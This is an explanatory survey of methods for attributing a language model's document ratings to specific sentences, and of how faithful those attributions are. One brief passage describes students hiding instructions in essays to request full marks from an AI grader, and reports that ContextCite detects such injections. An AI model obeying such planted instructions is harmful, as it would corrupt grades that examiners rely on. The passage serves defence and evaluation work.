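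Fisher Scope, a method introduced in the same study, scores tokens by how strongly a small change would shift the whole distribution of possible next tokens. It beat gradient times input in all twelve comparisons, mostly by small margins. Considering the whole distribution suits a rating, which depends on several probabilities at once, but the scores, like attention weights, don't show whether a token raised or lowered the rating.

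### Leave-one-out effects

Suppose the model's rating of the four-sentence study starts at 2.5, gains 1.0 if A or B or both are present, loses 0.8 if C is present, and gains 0.5 if D is present. The full text receives 2.5 + 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.2.

The leave-one-out effect of a sentence is the rating of the full text minus the rating without that sentence. Without C the rating is 4.0, so C's effect is −0.8. Without D it is 2.7, so D's effect is 0.5. Removing A leaves B in place and the rating stays at 3.2, so A's effect is zero. B's effect is zero for the same reason. Someone who saw only these four numbers would conclude that random allocation played no part in the rating. But removing A and B together lowers the rating to 2.2, a larger change than removing C or D.

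Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents such as financial filings and research papers repeat a fact needed to answer a question. For 19.5 per cent of the questions in their main sample, such a fact also appeared outside the marked location. In financial reports the figure was 54 per cent, though from only 26 questions. Trial reports probably repeat facts too, since the abstract usually restates the main points of the methods.

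They then hid the facts from four models that had answered correctly. When a fact had a copy elsewhere, 86 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers stayed correct after the marked location was hidden, but only 31 per cent did after every copy was hidden. When the fact appeared in only one place, 16 per cent of answers stayed correct after it was hidden. Across the models, 41 to 56 per cent of correct answers stayed correct when the marked location was hidden but not when every copy was. Each figure is based on only 25 to 32 answers, but the differences are large.

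Hiding every copy of a fact shows that an answer depends on it, but not where the model read it, because a model that used only A, only B or both could give the same results. This may not matter much for checking a grade, since the auditor mainly wants to know whether random allocation affected the grade.

Testing every pair of sentences would find overlaps like A and B, but 200 sentences form 19,900 pairs, and the test would still miss a fact stated three times. Finding passages that state the same thing and removing them as a group takes less computation. In three of the models, hiding the copies found by an automatic search had 78 per cent of the additional effect of hiding all the copies that annotators had found.

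### Shapley values

A Shapley value is the average change that a sentence makes when added, taken over all orders in which the sentences could be added:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of sentences that come before sentence i in a given order, and v(S) is the rating of a text containing only those sentences. Four sentences have 24 possible orders. A comes before B in 12 of them and adds 1.0 each time. In the other 12, B is already there and A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.5, and so is B's. C always subtracts 0.8 and D always adds 0.5.

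| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.7, the difference between the full rating of 3.2 and the 2.5 that the model gives with no sentences. Like AT2's additive scores, they correctly predict that removing A and B together lowers the rating by 1.0, but they also predict a drop of 0.5 from removing A alone, which doesn't change the rating.

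The gradient methods differ from each other in the same way. If A and B each had a strength from 0 to 1, their joint gain levelled off at 1.0, and the effects of C and D were proportional to strength, gradient times input would give the first row of the table. Integrated gradients, starting from an empty baseline, would give the second.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies Shapley values to documents that a model summarises. Shapley values are appealing because they are the only way of dividing a total that satisfies four conditions. The values must add up to the total, documents that contribute equally must receive equal values, a document that never changes anything must receive zero, and the values for a sum of two outputs must equal the sum of the values for each.

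The same paper points out that when many documents carry the same information, each receives a low value. It treats this as an advantage because low values discourage people from supplying duplicates. This would be a problem in a highlighted trial report. If three sentences reported random allocation, each would have a Shapley value of 0.33, and D, at 0.5, would look like the study's greatest strength even though random allocation was worth twice as much.

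*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups instead, which requires finding the groups first. If A and B are treated as one unit, that unit's Shapley value and leave-one-out effect are both 1.0.

SHAP is a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. One version, Kernel SHAP, estimates them by fitting a weighted sum to the model's outputs on texts with some sentences removed. Each text has the weight

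(d − 1) / [N · k · (d − k)]

where d is the number of sentences, k is the number kept, and N is the number of ways to choose k sentences from d. With four sentences, a text that keeps one or three has a weight of 0.25, and a text that keeps two has 0.125. The estimate therefore relies most on texts that are nearly empty or nearly complete.

### From paragraphs to phrases

Computing exact Shapley values for 200 sentences would require running the model on every possible combination of them, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ runs. Leave-one-out effects need 200 runs plus the original. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, reduce the number of runs with a method called MExGen. It scores large units such as paragraphs, splits only the highest-scoring ones into sentences, and then splits the most important sentences into phrases or words.

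MExGen can use leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP to compute the scores at each level. C-LIME removes a few units at a time and fits a weighted sum to the results, using five or ten runs per unit. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values from removals near the unit being scored.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested these methods on news summaries and on answers to questions about short passages. They removed up to 20 per cent of the text in order of importance and measured how much the output changed. MExGen did better than an existing version of SHAP in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and leave-one-out did almost as well as the more elaborate methods. In all six comparisons, C-LIME also did better than asking the model itself to rank the passages, although its lead on one dataset with the large model DeepSeek-V3 was only 14.1 to 13.5.

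This procedure needs some changes to work with ratings. MExGen usually measures how far the output moves from the original, so any influential passage scores highly. If it used the expected rating instead, a paragraph containing the dropouts would have a strongly negative score, and MExGen would never split it because it splits only the highest-scoring passages. It would have to select passages by the absolute value of their scores.

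Repetition is harder to handle. If A were in the abstract and B in the methods section, removing either paragraph alone would leave the rating unchanged. Both paragraphs would score zero for random allocation, and the search might never reach the sentences in them. L-SHAP has a similar weakness, because it would rarely remove two distant copies together.

### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

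*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses random deletions like those that calibrate AT2, but it keeps each sentence with 50 per cent probability and fits new scores for every text. The scores are the weights in a sum that predicts how likely the model is to produce its original response, given which sentences remain. A penalty sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter.

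That assumption keeps down the number of runs needed, which grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. By this formula, 200 sentences would need only about 16 per cent more runs if k stays the same. But a grade may depend on far more sentences than a single statement in a summary does, so 32 runs may be too few for an essay.

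On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention and gradient size. Its random deletions also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP's weighting, especially with few runs.

ContextCite is good at finding instructions hidden in a text, which matters for grading because a student could hide a request for full marks in an essay. It ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence in 85 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of attack.

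Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the weighted sum to fail when many sentences contain the same information. The four-sentence study shows how. Without the penalty, and with every combination included, the best fit is

2.75 + 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.8c + 0.5d

where each letter is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it isn't. For the full text this gives 3.45 instead of 3.2. Without A it gives 2.95, although the rating is still 3.2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some deletions out of the fit and checking the predictions against them, and errors like these would show up in that check.

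The scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. If five sentences all report random allocation, each one changes the rating only when the other four are missing, which happens in one of 16 random deletions. Each sentence would receive a weight of about 0.06, and the penalty might then remove all five from the explanation.

### Models behind an interface

Methods based on removing text work with commercial models, but the runs cost money. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no new runs of the target model to explain a response. It collects prompts and responses from the target model and trains a much smaller model, a surrogate, to recognise which prompts and responses belong together. It then uses the surrogate to train a second network to pick out the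 prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence of the response.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote biographies from lists of facts, and in 58 per cent of cases the network's top choice had one of the two highest leave-one-out scores. The top choice agreed with simple text matching in 71 per cent of cases, although ties in the matching scores make agreement easier. This is useful for tracing a statement to its source, but a rating of "3" has no wording to match with the document.

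One could instead train a surrogate to predict ratings from documents, but it would learn from patterns across those documents. If leading universities usually ran better trials, the surrogate might give D credit that belonged to A, or the reverse. Rezaee and colleagues likewise describe their method as observational rather than causal. Random deletion avoids confusing A's effect with D's because chance decides which sentences are present.

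The table compares how much computation each method needs for a document of 200 sentences. For the multi-level search, we assume that the document has 20 paragraphs of ten sentences each, and that the search splits three paragraphs into sentences, then three of those sentences into four phrases each.

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1, plus 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients with 20 points | 20, plus 20 backward passes |
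| Leave-one-out, every sentence | 201 |
| Leave-one-out, multi-level search | 63 |
| C-LIME, every sentence | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Shapley values estimated from 50 random orders | about 10,000 |
| ContextCite, in the range tested | 32 to 256 |
| Trained surrogate | 0, after training |

With fifty random orders, A's estimated value of 0.5 would still have a standard error of about 0.07, because A adds either 1.0 or nothing in each order. Thelwall and Yang found that the expected rating from a commercial interface can differ between identical queries, so measuring a small effect there also means repeating each run and averaging the results.

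### The impossibility theorems

Readers often use an attribution score to predict how a change to the document would change the model's judgement. If the dropouts score −0.8, a reader may infer that fewer dropouts would have earned a better rating. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large class of methods this inference can be no better than a guess.

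The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output at the baseline. Linear means that when the output is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Plain gradients and leave-one-out effects are not complete, so the theorems don't apply to them.

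Suppose two models rate a study 4 when no patients drop out and 3 when 40 per cent do. With no dropouts as the baseline, the dropouts get an attribution score of −1 in both models. In the first model, the rating falls steadily from 4 to 3. In the second, it falls to 2.8 at 30 per cent and then climbs back to 3 at 40 per cent. Reducing the dropouts to 35 per cent would raise the first model's rating to 3.125 and lower the second's to 2.9. The score measures the total change between no dropouts and 40 per cent, so it doesn't show how a small change near 40 per cent would affect the rating.

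Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any local behaviour and any score, as long as the models can be moderately complex, as neural networks can. A feature can therefore have a positive score even if increasing it wouldn't raise the output, or a score of zero even if changing it would affect the output.

The proof concerns features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few possible values. A sentence has only two, present or absent, but Shapley values can mislead there too. Suppose one model adds 0.5 to a document's rating for sentence A and 0.5 for sentence B, while a second model adds 1.0 if either or both are present. In a document with both sentences, A and B have the same Shapley values under either model, but deleting A lowers the rating only in the first.

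The theorems show what can happen across all models of a certain complexity, but trained models might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test of whether a feature mattered locally or which way to change it. Gradients and LIME, the method that C-LIME adapts, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images. None of these networks processed text, so the results don't show how often the inference fails for graded documents.

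The theorems don't apply to making the change and running the model again, because this measures the effect directly instead of inferring it from a score. If someone wants to know whether a 35 per cent dropout rate would have earned a better rating, one run on the edited report shows this for that report, apart from any variation between runs. Questions that cover many possible changes need more runs. In one of the paper's examples, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs.

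Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then choosing a method that addresses it directly. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to components inside a model. Its method learns a ranking by repeatedly keeping a random number of top-ranked components, replacing the others with their values from a different prompt, and adjusting the ranking to preserve the original output. It scored 5.6 on a benchmark for locating important components, compared with 1.95 for the next best method. These results cover attention heads, feed-forward blocks and weights, so they don't show that the method would find the right sentences in an essay.

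Which edit to make to a document also depends on the question. Deleting D tests whether mentioning a leading university raised the rating, while replacing it with "The authors work at a small college" tests whether the university's standing raised it. A single attribution score for D can't distinguish between these two effects.

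## How highlighted text is tested

If a highlighted passage determined a rating, removing the passage should change the rating, and showing the model only that passage should leave the rating mostly unchanged. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these two expectations into measures that many later studies use.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted part. Then

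comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's probability for its answer falls when the highlight is removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only the highlight is kept. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If a model gives "3" a probability of 0.40 on the full text, 0.15 without the highlight and 0.35 on the highlight alone, comprehensiveness is 0.25 and sufficiency is 0.05.

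For ratings, one can instead use the size of the change in the expected rating. The table uses this measure for the four-sentence study. The study's rating starts at 2.5, rises by 1.0 if it contains A, B or both, falls by 0.8 if it contains C, and rises by 0.5 if it contains D.

| Highlight | Rating without it | Comprehensiveness | Rating from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
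| A and B | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 3.2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

A alone does as well on sufficiency as A and B together, but its comprehensiveness is zero because B can replace it. Removing C changes the rating a great deal, yet C alone gives a rating further from 3.2 than an empty page does. A specialist would probably highlight A, B and C, but the comprehensiveness of that highlight is only 0.2 because the effects of removing merits and a fault together offset each other. A test on ratings should therefore remove merits and faults separately.

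### Deletion curves

Both measures require deciding how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. A deletion curve plots the model's output as text is removed, starting with the highest-ranked, and falls faster if the method ranked the influential text first. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of a prompt in this order and measures the area under the curve.

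On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. On articles about clinical trials, attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the human markings, while no other method exceeded 0.016. But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for random scores. The model was poor at this task, with an F1 score of 0.429, but this is still a case where the highlights look right and have no measurable effect on the output.

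A deletion curve tests only the order of the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a measure called infidelity, which also tests the size of the scores. It is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the model's output. For the four-sentence study, Shapley values have a squared error of 0.25 for removing A alone and zero for removing A and B together. For leave-one-out effects, the errors are zero and 1.0. Which method looks more faithful therefore depends on the deletions the tester chooses.

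### Damage and lost evidence

The main fault of these tests is that a text with words removed is unlike anything the model saw in training. The score may change because the text is damaged rather than because evidence was lost.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the problem can be for images. The classifier was right on 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs. When a random 90 per cent of each image was replaced with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new model trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so the altered images still contained most of the useful information.

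Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's importance is the difference between the model's output for that word and its output when BERT's mask token replaces it. The training examples never contained the mask token, so the model's output for it is arbitrary, depending largely on the random numbers from which training started.

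*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out two further difficulties with language models: a model may ignore the input and answer from what it already knows, and unnatural text may trigger odd behaviour such as a refusal. For instance, a model might give a famous trial the same rating after the methods section is removed because it recognises the trial.

Developers could also exploit the difference between whole and altered texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this with an added component that detects altered texts. On articles about clinical trials, the comprehensiveness of random highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2 per cent.

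### Reducing the damage

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the changed input must be of a kind the model was trained on.

The easiest precaution is to compare the effect of deleting the highlighted text with the effect of deleting random text of the same length. If removing a highlighted paragraph moves the rating by 0.5 and removing other paragraphs moves it by 0.4, the highlighted paragraph matters little more than the others. The random deletions should also have the same shape as the highlight. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, trained models on bird photographs with half of each image missing. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the missing pixels were scattered and 28 per cent when they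 formed a single rectangle. By the same reasoning, a highlighted paragraph should be compared with another paragraph, not with scattered words.

Another remedy is to replace the highlighted words with natural text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second model as an editor to write the replacements. The edited texts consistently resembled the kind of text the tested model was trained on, even when that model had no special training for the test. However, the replacement text has its own content, so the result depends on what the editor writes. *Double Trouble* (2021) uses a simpler version that replaces each word with BERT's most likely suggestion. That suggestion may be a synonym, which would make an important word look unimportant.

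Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random tokens from short texts. Accuracy usually fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or stopped the classifier from attending to them. When they averaged over replacements suggested by a language model, accuracy was regularly more than 10 percentage points lower than with the best method, perhaps because fluent replacements can mislead the classifier.

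They also trained models on complete texts together with copies with most of their words removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on damaged ones by up to 22.9 points. On articles about clinical trials, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 47.6 to 34.0 points. Much of the original score may have arisen because the model had not been trained on damaged text, although the two scores come from differently trained models. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses the same kind of training and also checks that each masked text is still within the range of texts the model was trained on.

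Someone testing a commercial model can't retrain it, but can remove whole sentences from the document. This works well for testing comprehensiveness, because a trial report that lacks one sentence still reads like a trial report. It works less well for testing sufficiency, because a report consisting only of sentence A is as strange as one with many gaps. Rezaee and colleagues run both tests on whole sentences and subtract one result from the other, so their score combines a test on fairly natural text with a test on much less natural text.

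### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues devised a test called remove-and-retrain. They scored every pixel of every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with a constant value, trained new models on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. If a scoring method finds the informative pixels, accuracy should fall steeply. They trained five models on each of 540 altered datasets. Gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random scores at finding the informative pixels.

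Hooker and colleagues used an artificial example, in which only four of 16 inputs carried information, to show what retraining adds. They removed those four last, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the order were a good one, but with retraining it stayed level until 75 per cent of the inputs had gone and only the informative ones were left.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text. A model can stay accurate after some evidence is removed if the document contains a second copy of it, so they recomputed the scores after each round of removal and retraining. A faithful method would then mark the second copy next. On hospital discharge summaries about diabetes, only this version of the test showed gradients to be faithful.

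No method scored best for every model and task. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 56.7 per cent on pairs of sentences and −27.9 per cent, with a wide margin of error, on one set of artificial stories. A score of zero means no better than random removal. Madsen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring faithfulness for each combination of model and task.

Retraining can also leak the answer. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains is a sign of a positive review, and the new model can learn this. The leak makes a method look less faithful than it is.

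Song and colleagues found an error in the other direction. Blurring an image heatmap can't add information about the model, but it improved the remove-and-retrain result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the maximum over neighbouring pixels improved it in 74. Heatmaps with solid patches apparently score better on this test, so a better result doesn't show that a heatmap contains more information about the model. The experiments cover only images, but a method that highlights whole phrases might gain a similar advantage on text.

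Even a clean result applies only to the newly trained models. An exam board that ran the test would learn whether the highlighted words help models of that design predict grades, but not whether its own grading model used them.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

Some newer tests remove words at random, with probabilities that come from the attribution scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a basic flaw in these tests. The sufficiency version keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, from 0 to 1, and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. It then calculates

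sufficiency = (Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

where Δ is the change in the output probabilities and Δ₀ is the change when every token is blank. Negative results count as zero. Here, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' version, higher is better.

The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and ranked second of eight methods.

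The correction raises every score to the same power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 average 0.325. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5. Their order is unchanged, but the test now keeps two of the four words on average instead of 1.3. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. A matching measure for comprehensiveness removes words with these probabilities instead of keeping them.

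The table shows results for six of the methods on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing measures the effect of blanking a token inside the model.

| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original sufficiency | Corrected sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
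| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The two columns of scores are on different scales, but the order changes completely. Attention and value zeroing move from the bottom to the top, and random scores drop to last place. Random scores also came last for sufficiency on average across all five datasets and both main models.

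The results for comprehensiveness are less reassuring. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but on Llama random scores beat attention, value zeroing and one other method. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines by what worked best on these same measures for each dataset and model, which favours it in the comparison. The test still blanks embeddings, so the input remains unnatural.

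Different measures can still disagree after one of them is corrected. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work in which the explanations that needed the fewest deletions to change a prediction could have the worst sufficiency.

### When methods agree with one another

When several methods highlight the same sentence, their agreement may not confirm that the sentence influenced the model's judgement. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether methods that agree with each other also agree with measured effects, using features inside GPT-2 Small. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text.

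Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers to predict from features inside GPT-2 whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a form of gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to the classifiers' output. To measure the features' real effects, they increased 116 of them, one at a time, inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful".

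For the more complex classifier, the rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and the lowest was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. None of the methods predicted the direction of the effects. The simpler classifier was linear, which makes the three methods mathematically identical, so they agreed perfectly. Their correlation with the direction of the effects was still only −0.05.

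An important weakness of this comparison is that the scores explain the small classifiers, whereas the interventions measure GPT-2. A perfect explanation of a classifier could still fail to predict what GPT-2 does, so the low correlations don't prove that the attribution methods explained the classifiers incorrectly. The study also covers only one layer of one small, old model on one task.

The figures are weak evidence of how well heatmaps work on input text, because they were measured on features rather than passages and nobody deleted sentences to obtain them. But the reason the methods agree still applies to text. They all multiply a distance from a baseline by some kind of slope, so they can share the same errors. Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that a correlation between attention and gradients can't establish faithfulness when neither method has been shown to be faithful. If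 three heatmaps highlight random allocation in a trial report, the auditor still has to remove every mention of it and rerun the model.

### Planted evidence

Another approach is to create a case where the right answer is known. Madsen and colleagues describe tests in which researchers add an artificial cue to real texts, train a model to rely on it, and check whether attribution methods find it. They consider this the most valid of the earlier approaches. For a grader, one could add the word "notwithstanding" to the best essays in the training data and see whether the heatmaps mark it. The tester must also confirm that adding the word raises the grade, because the model may not have learned to use it.

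Xie and Al-Moubayed also used planted changes. In one set of pairs they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and in another they deleted the only emotional word. They checked whether the attribution scores ranked changed features above unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but 0.520 for deletions, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletion pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly. A method that finds added evidence may therefore miss the effect of an omission, such as a trial report's failure to mention dropouts.

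*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) plants invented facts in training documents and tests whether methods can trace a model's answers back to them. The methods did worse with repeated facts and distracting documents. The evidence usually sat in a few tokens, and using only the highest token scores instead of averaging over the document raised the share of the right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The paper studies training data rather than the text a model is reading, but sentence highlights also depend on how one combines token scores, and averaging over a long sentence could hide one decisive number.

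Planted cues are usually simpler than the qualities that earn a grade. Madsen and colleagues note that a model may behave very differently on texts with an artificial cue, so success on these texts shows only that a method can find cues of that kind. Likewise, ContextCite's success at finding hidden instructions is little evidence that it could explain why an argument seemed weak.

### Randomising the model's weights

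If a heatmap explains what a model learned, destroying what it learned should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps. In a second check, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels. Heatmaps made from plain gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, gave almost the same maps even as the weights were replaced. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

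Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible in their heatmaps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so someone looking only at the picture could have mistaken the heatmap for a working model's. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately.

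*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of these tests depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed on constructed images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that similarity scores can stay high because some structure of the input survives the randomisation.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied the randomisation check to BERT. The maps from integrated gradients looked arbitrary from the first randomised layer onwards, a better result than for images, although the similarity measurements averaged only ten texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from language models with up to seven billion parameters,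 then had another language model describe each feature and predict where it would be active. The automated scores for these descriptions were similar for trained and randomised models. The study tested feature descriptions rather than heatmaps, but it shows that a convincing explanation can come from a model that has learned nothing.

The check is easy to pass. Even a program that generated arbitrary scores from the model's weights would pass, because its scores would change whenever the weights did.

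### What a passed test supports

| Test passed | What a reader may then say |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, compared with random passages of equal length | Removing this highlight changes the verdict more than removing similar amounts of other text. |
| Sufficiency | The highlighted text is enough for roughly this verdict, though other passages may be enough too. |
| Deletion curve | On documents like those tested, the method tends to rank influential text first. |
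| Remove-and-retrain | The marked words help newly trained models of this design to predict the correct label. |
| Comparison with equal retained text | One method's lead over another did not come from keeping more words. |
| Planted evidence | The method can find this kind of cue in this model. |
| Weight randomisation | The heatmap depends on the model's learned weights. |

Only the tests in the first two rows can support a claim about a particular verdict. To claim that the university named in sentence D raised a study's rating, an auditor has to change D in that study.

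## What highlights revealed in graded lessons and court cases

Two studies from 2026 ran removal tests on documents that people judge as part of their work. One used transcripts of school lessons. The other used cases before a human rights court, and a legal expert also assessed its highlights.

### Ratings of teachers' feedback

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, had models rate the feedback that teachers gave in elementary mathematics lessons. The transcripts came in 6,005 segments of up to 15 minutes, each with an expert's rating from 1 to 7. Teachers earn a high rating by asking probing questions, building on students' answers and clearing up misunderstandings. The researchers trained the models on 4,775 segments and tested them on the other 1,230.

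Eight of the models were small models such as BERT, trained on the experts' ratings. They encoded each sentence separately, combined the sentences with an attention layer and output a single number. SHAP then estimated each sentence's contribution to that number. The other nine were general language models such as Qwen3 235B, whose only guidance was a prompt with seven rated examples. They then received a second prompt to list the ten sentences that most influenced the rating.

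SHAP and the language models rarely selected the same sentences. Their average Jaccard index was 0.085. This index is the number of sentences that two sets share divided by the number in either set, so two sets of ten have an index of 0.053 if they share one sentence and 0.111 if they share two.

The researchers removed the ten chosen sentences one at a time and had the same model rerate the segment after each removal. For six models, they also removed random sentences of matching length. The table gives the average fall in the rating per removed sentence and the standard deviation of each model's ratings.

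| Model | Sentences chosen by | Fall per chosen sentence | Fall per random sentence | Standard deviation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | 0.017 | −0.008 | 1.60 |
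| Mistral Small | the model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.77 |

### Whether SHAP was more faithful

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' own choices. The removal results don't establish this, because SHAP explained only the small models and the language models explained only themselves. Any difference could come from the method or the models. The largest fall among all 17 models also came from Qwen3 235B's own choices, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion.

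Qwen3's lead depends on the tenth removal, however. After nine removals, its rating had fallen by 0.247 in total and BERT large's by 0.315. Removing the tenth sentence, supposedly the least important of the ten, then lowered Qwen3's rating by another 0.141. Qwen3 often listed fewer than ten sentences, and Mixtral 8×7B, which did so most often, shows a similar drop at the last step. The drop may therefore have more to do with incomplete lists than with the tenth sentence.

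The comparison also depends on the scale. Measured in standard deviations of each model's ratings, ten removals lowered the rating by 0.80 for BERT large, 0.34 for Qwen3 and 0.31 for DeBERTa V3 large. On this measure, SHAP's choices look much better for BERT large but not for DeBERTa V3 large.

Some features of the test put the language models at a disadvantage. They gave whole-number ratings, which hide small shifts in probability, while the small models' ratings could move by any fraction. The prompt for choosing sentences also said the rating was an expert's, although it was a model's own prediction. Qwen3 was therefore explaining why an expert might have given that rating, rather than what had determined its own.

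SHAP scores sentences by leaving them out, so its scores should do well on a removal test. This is useful for predicting the effect of removing text, but it makes the comparison with a model that simply names ten sentences rather uneven.

Another weakness of the averages, for both methods, is that rises and falls cancel out. If removing a sentence lowers one lesson's rating by 0.3 and raises another's by 0.3, the average change is zero. The prompt asked for sentences that showed poor feedback as well as good, and removing an example of poor feedback should raise the rating. Averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction, would have measured influence better and shown whether random deletions really left the ratings unchanged.

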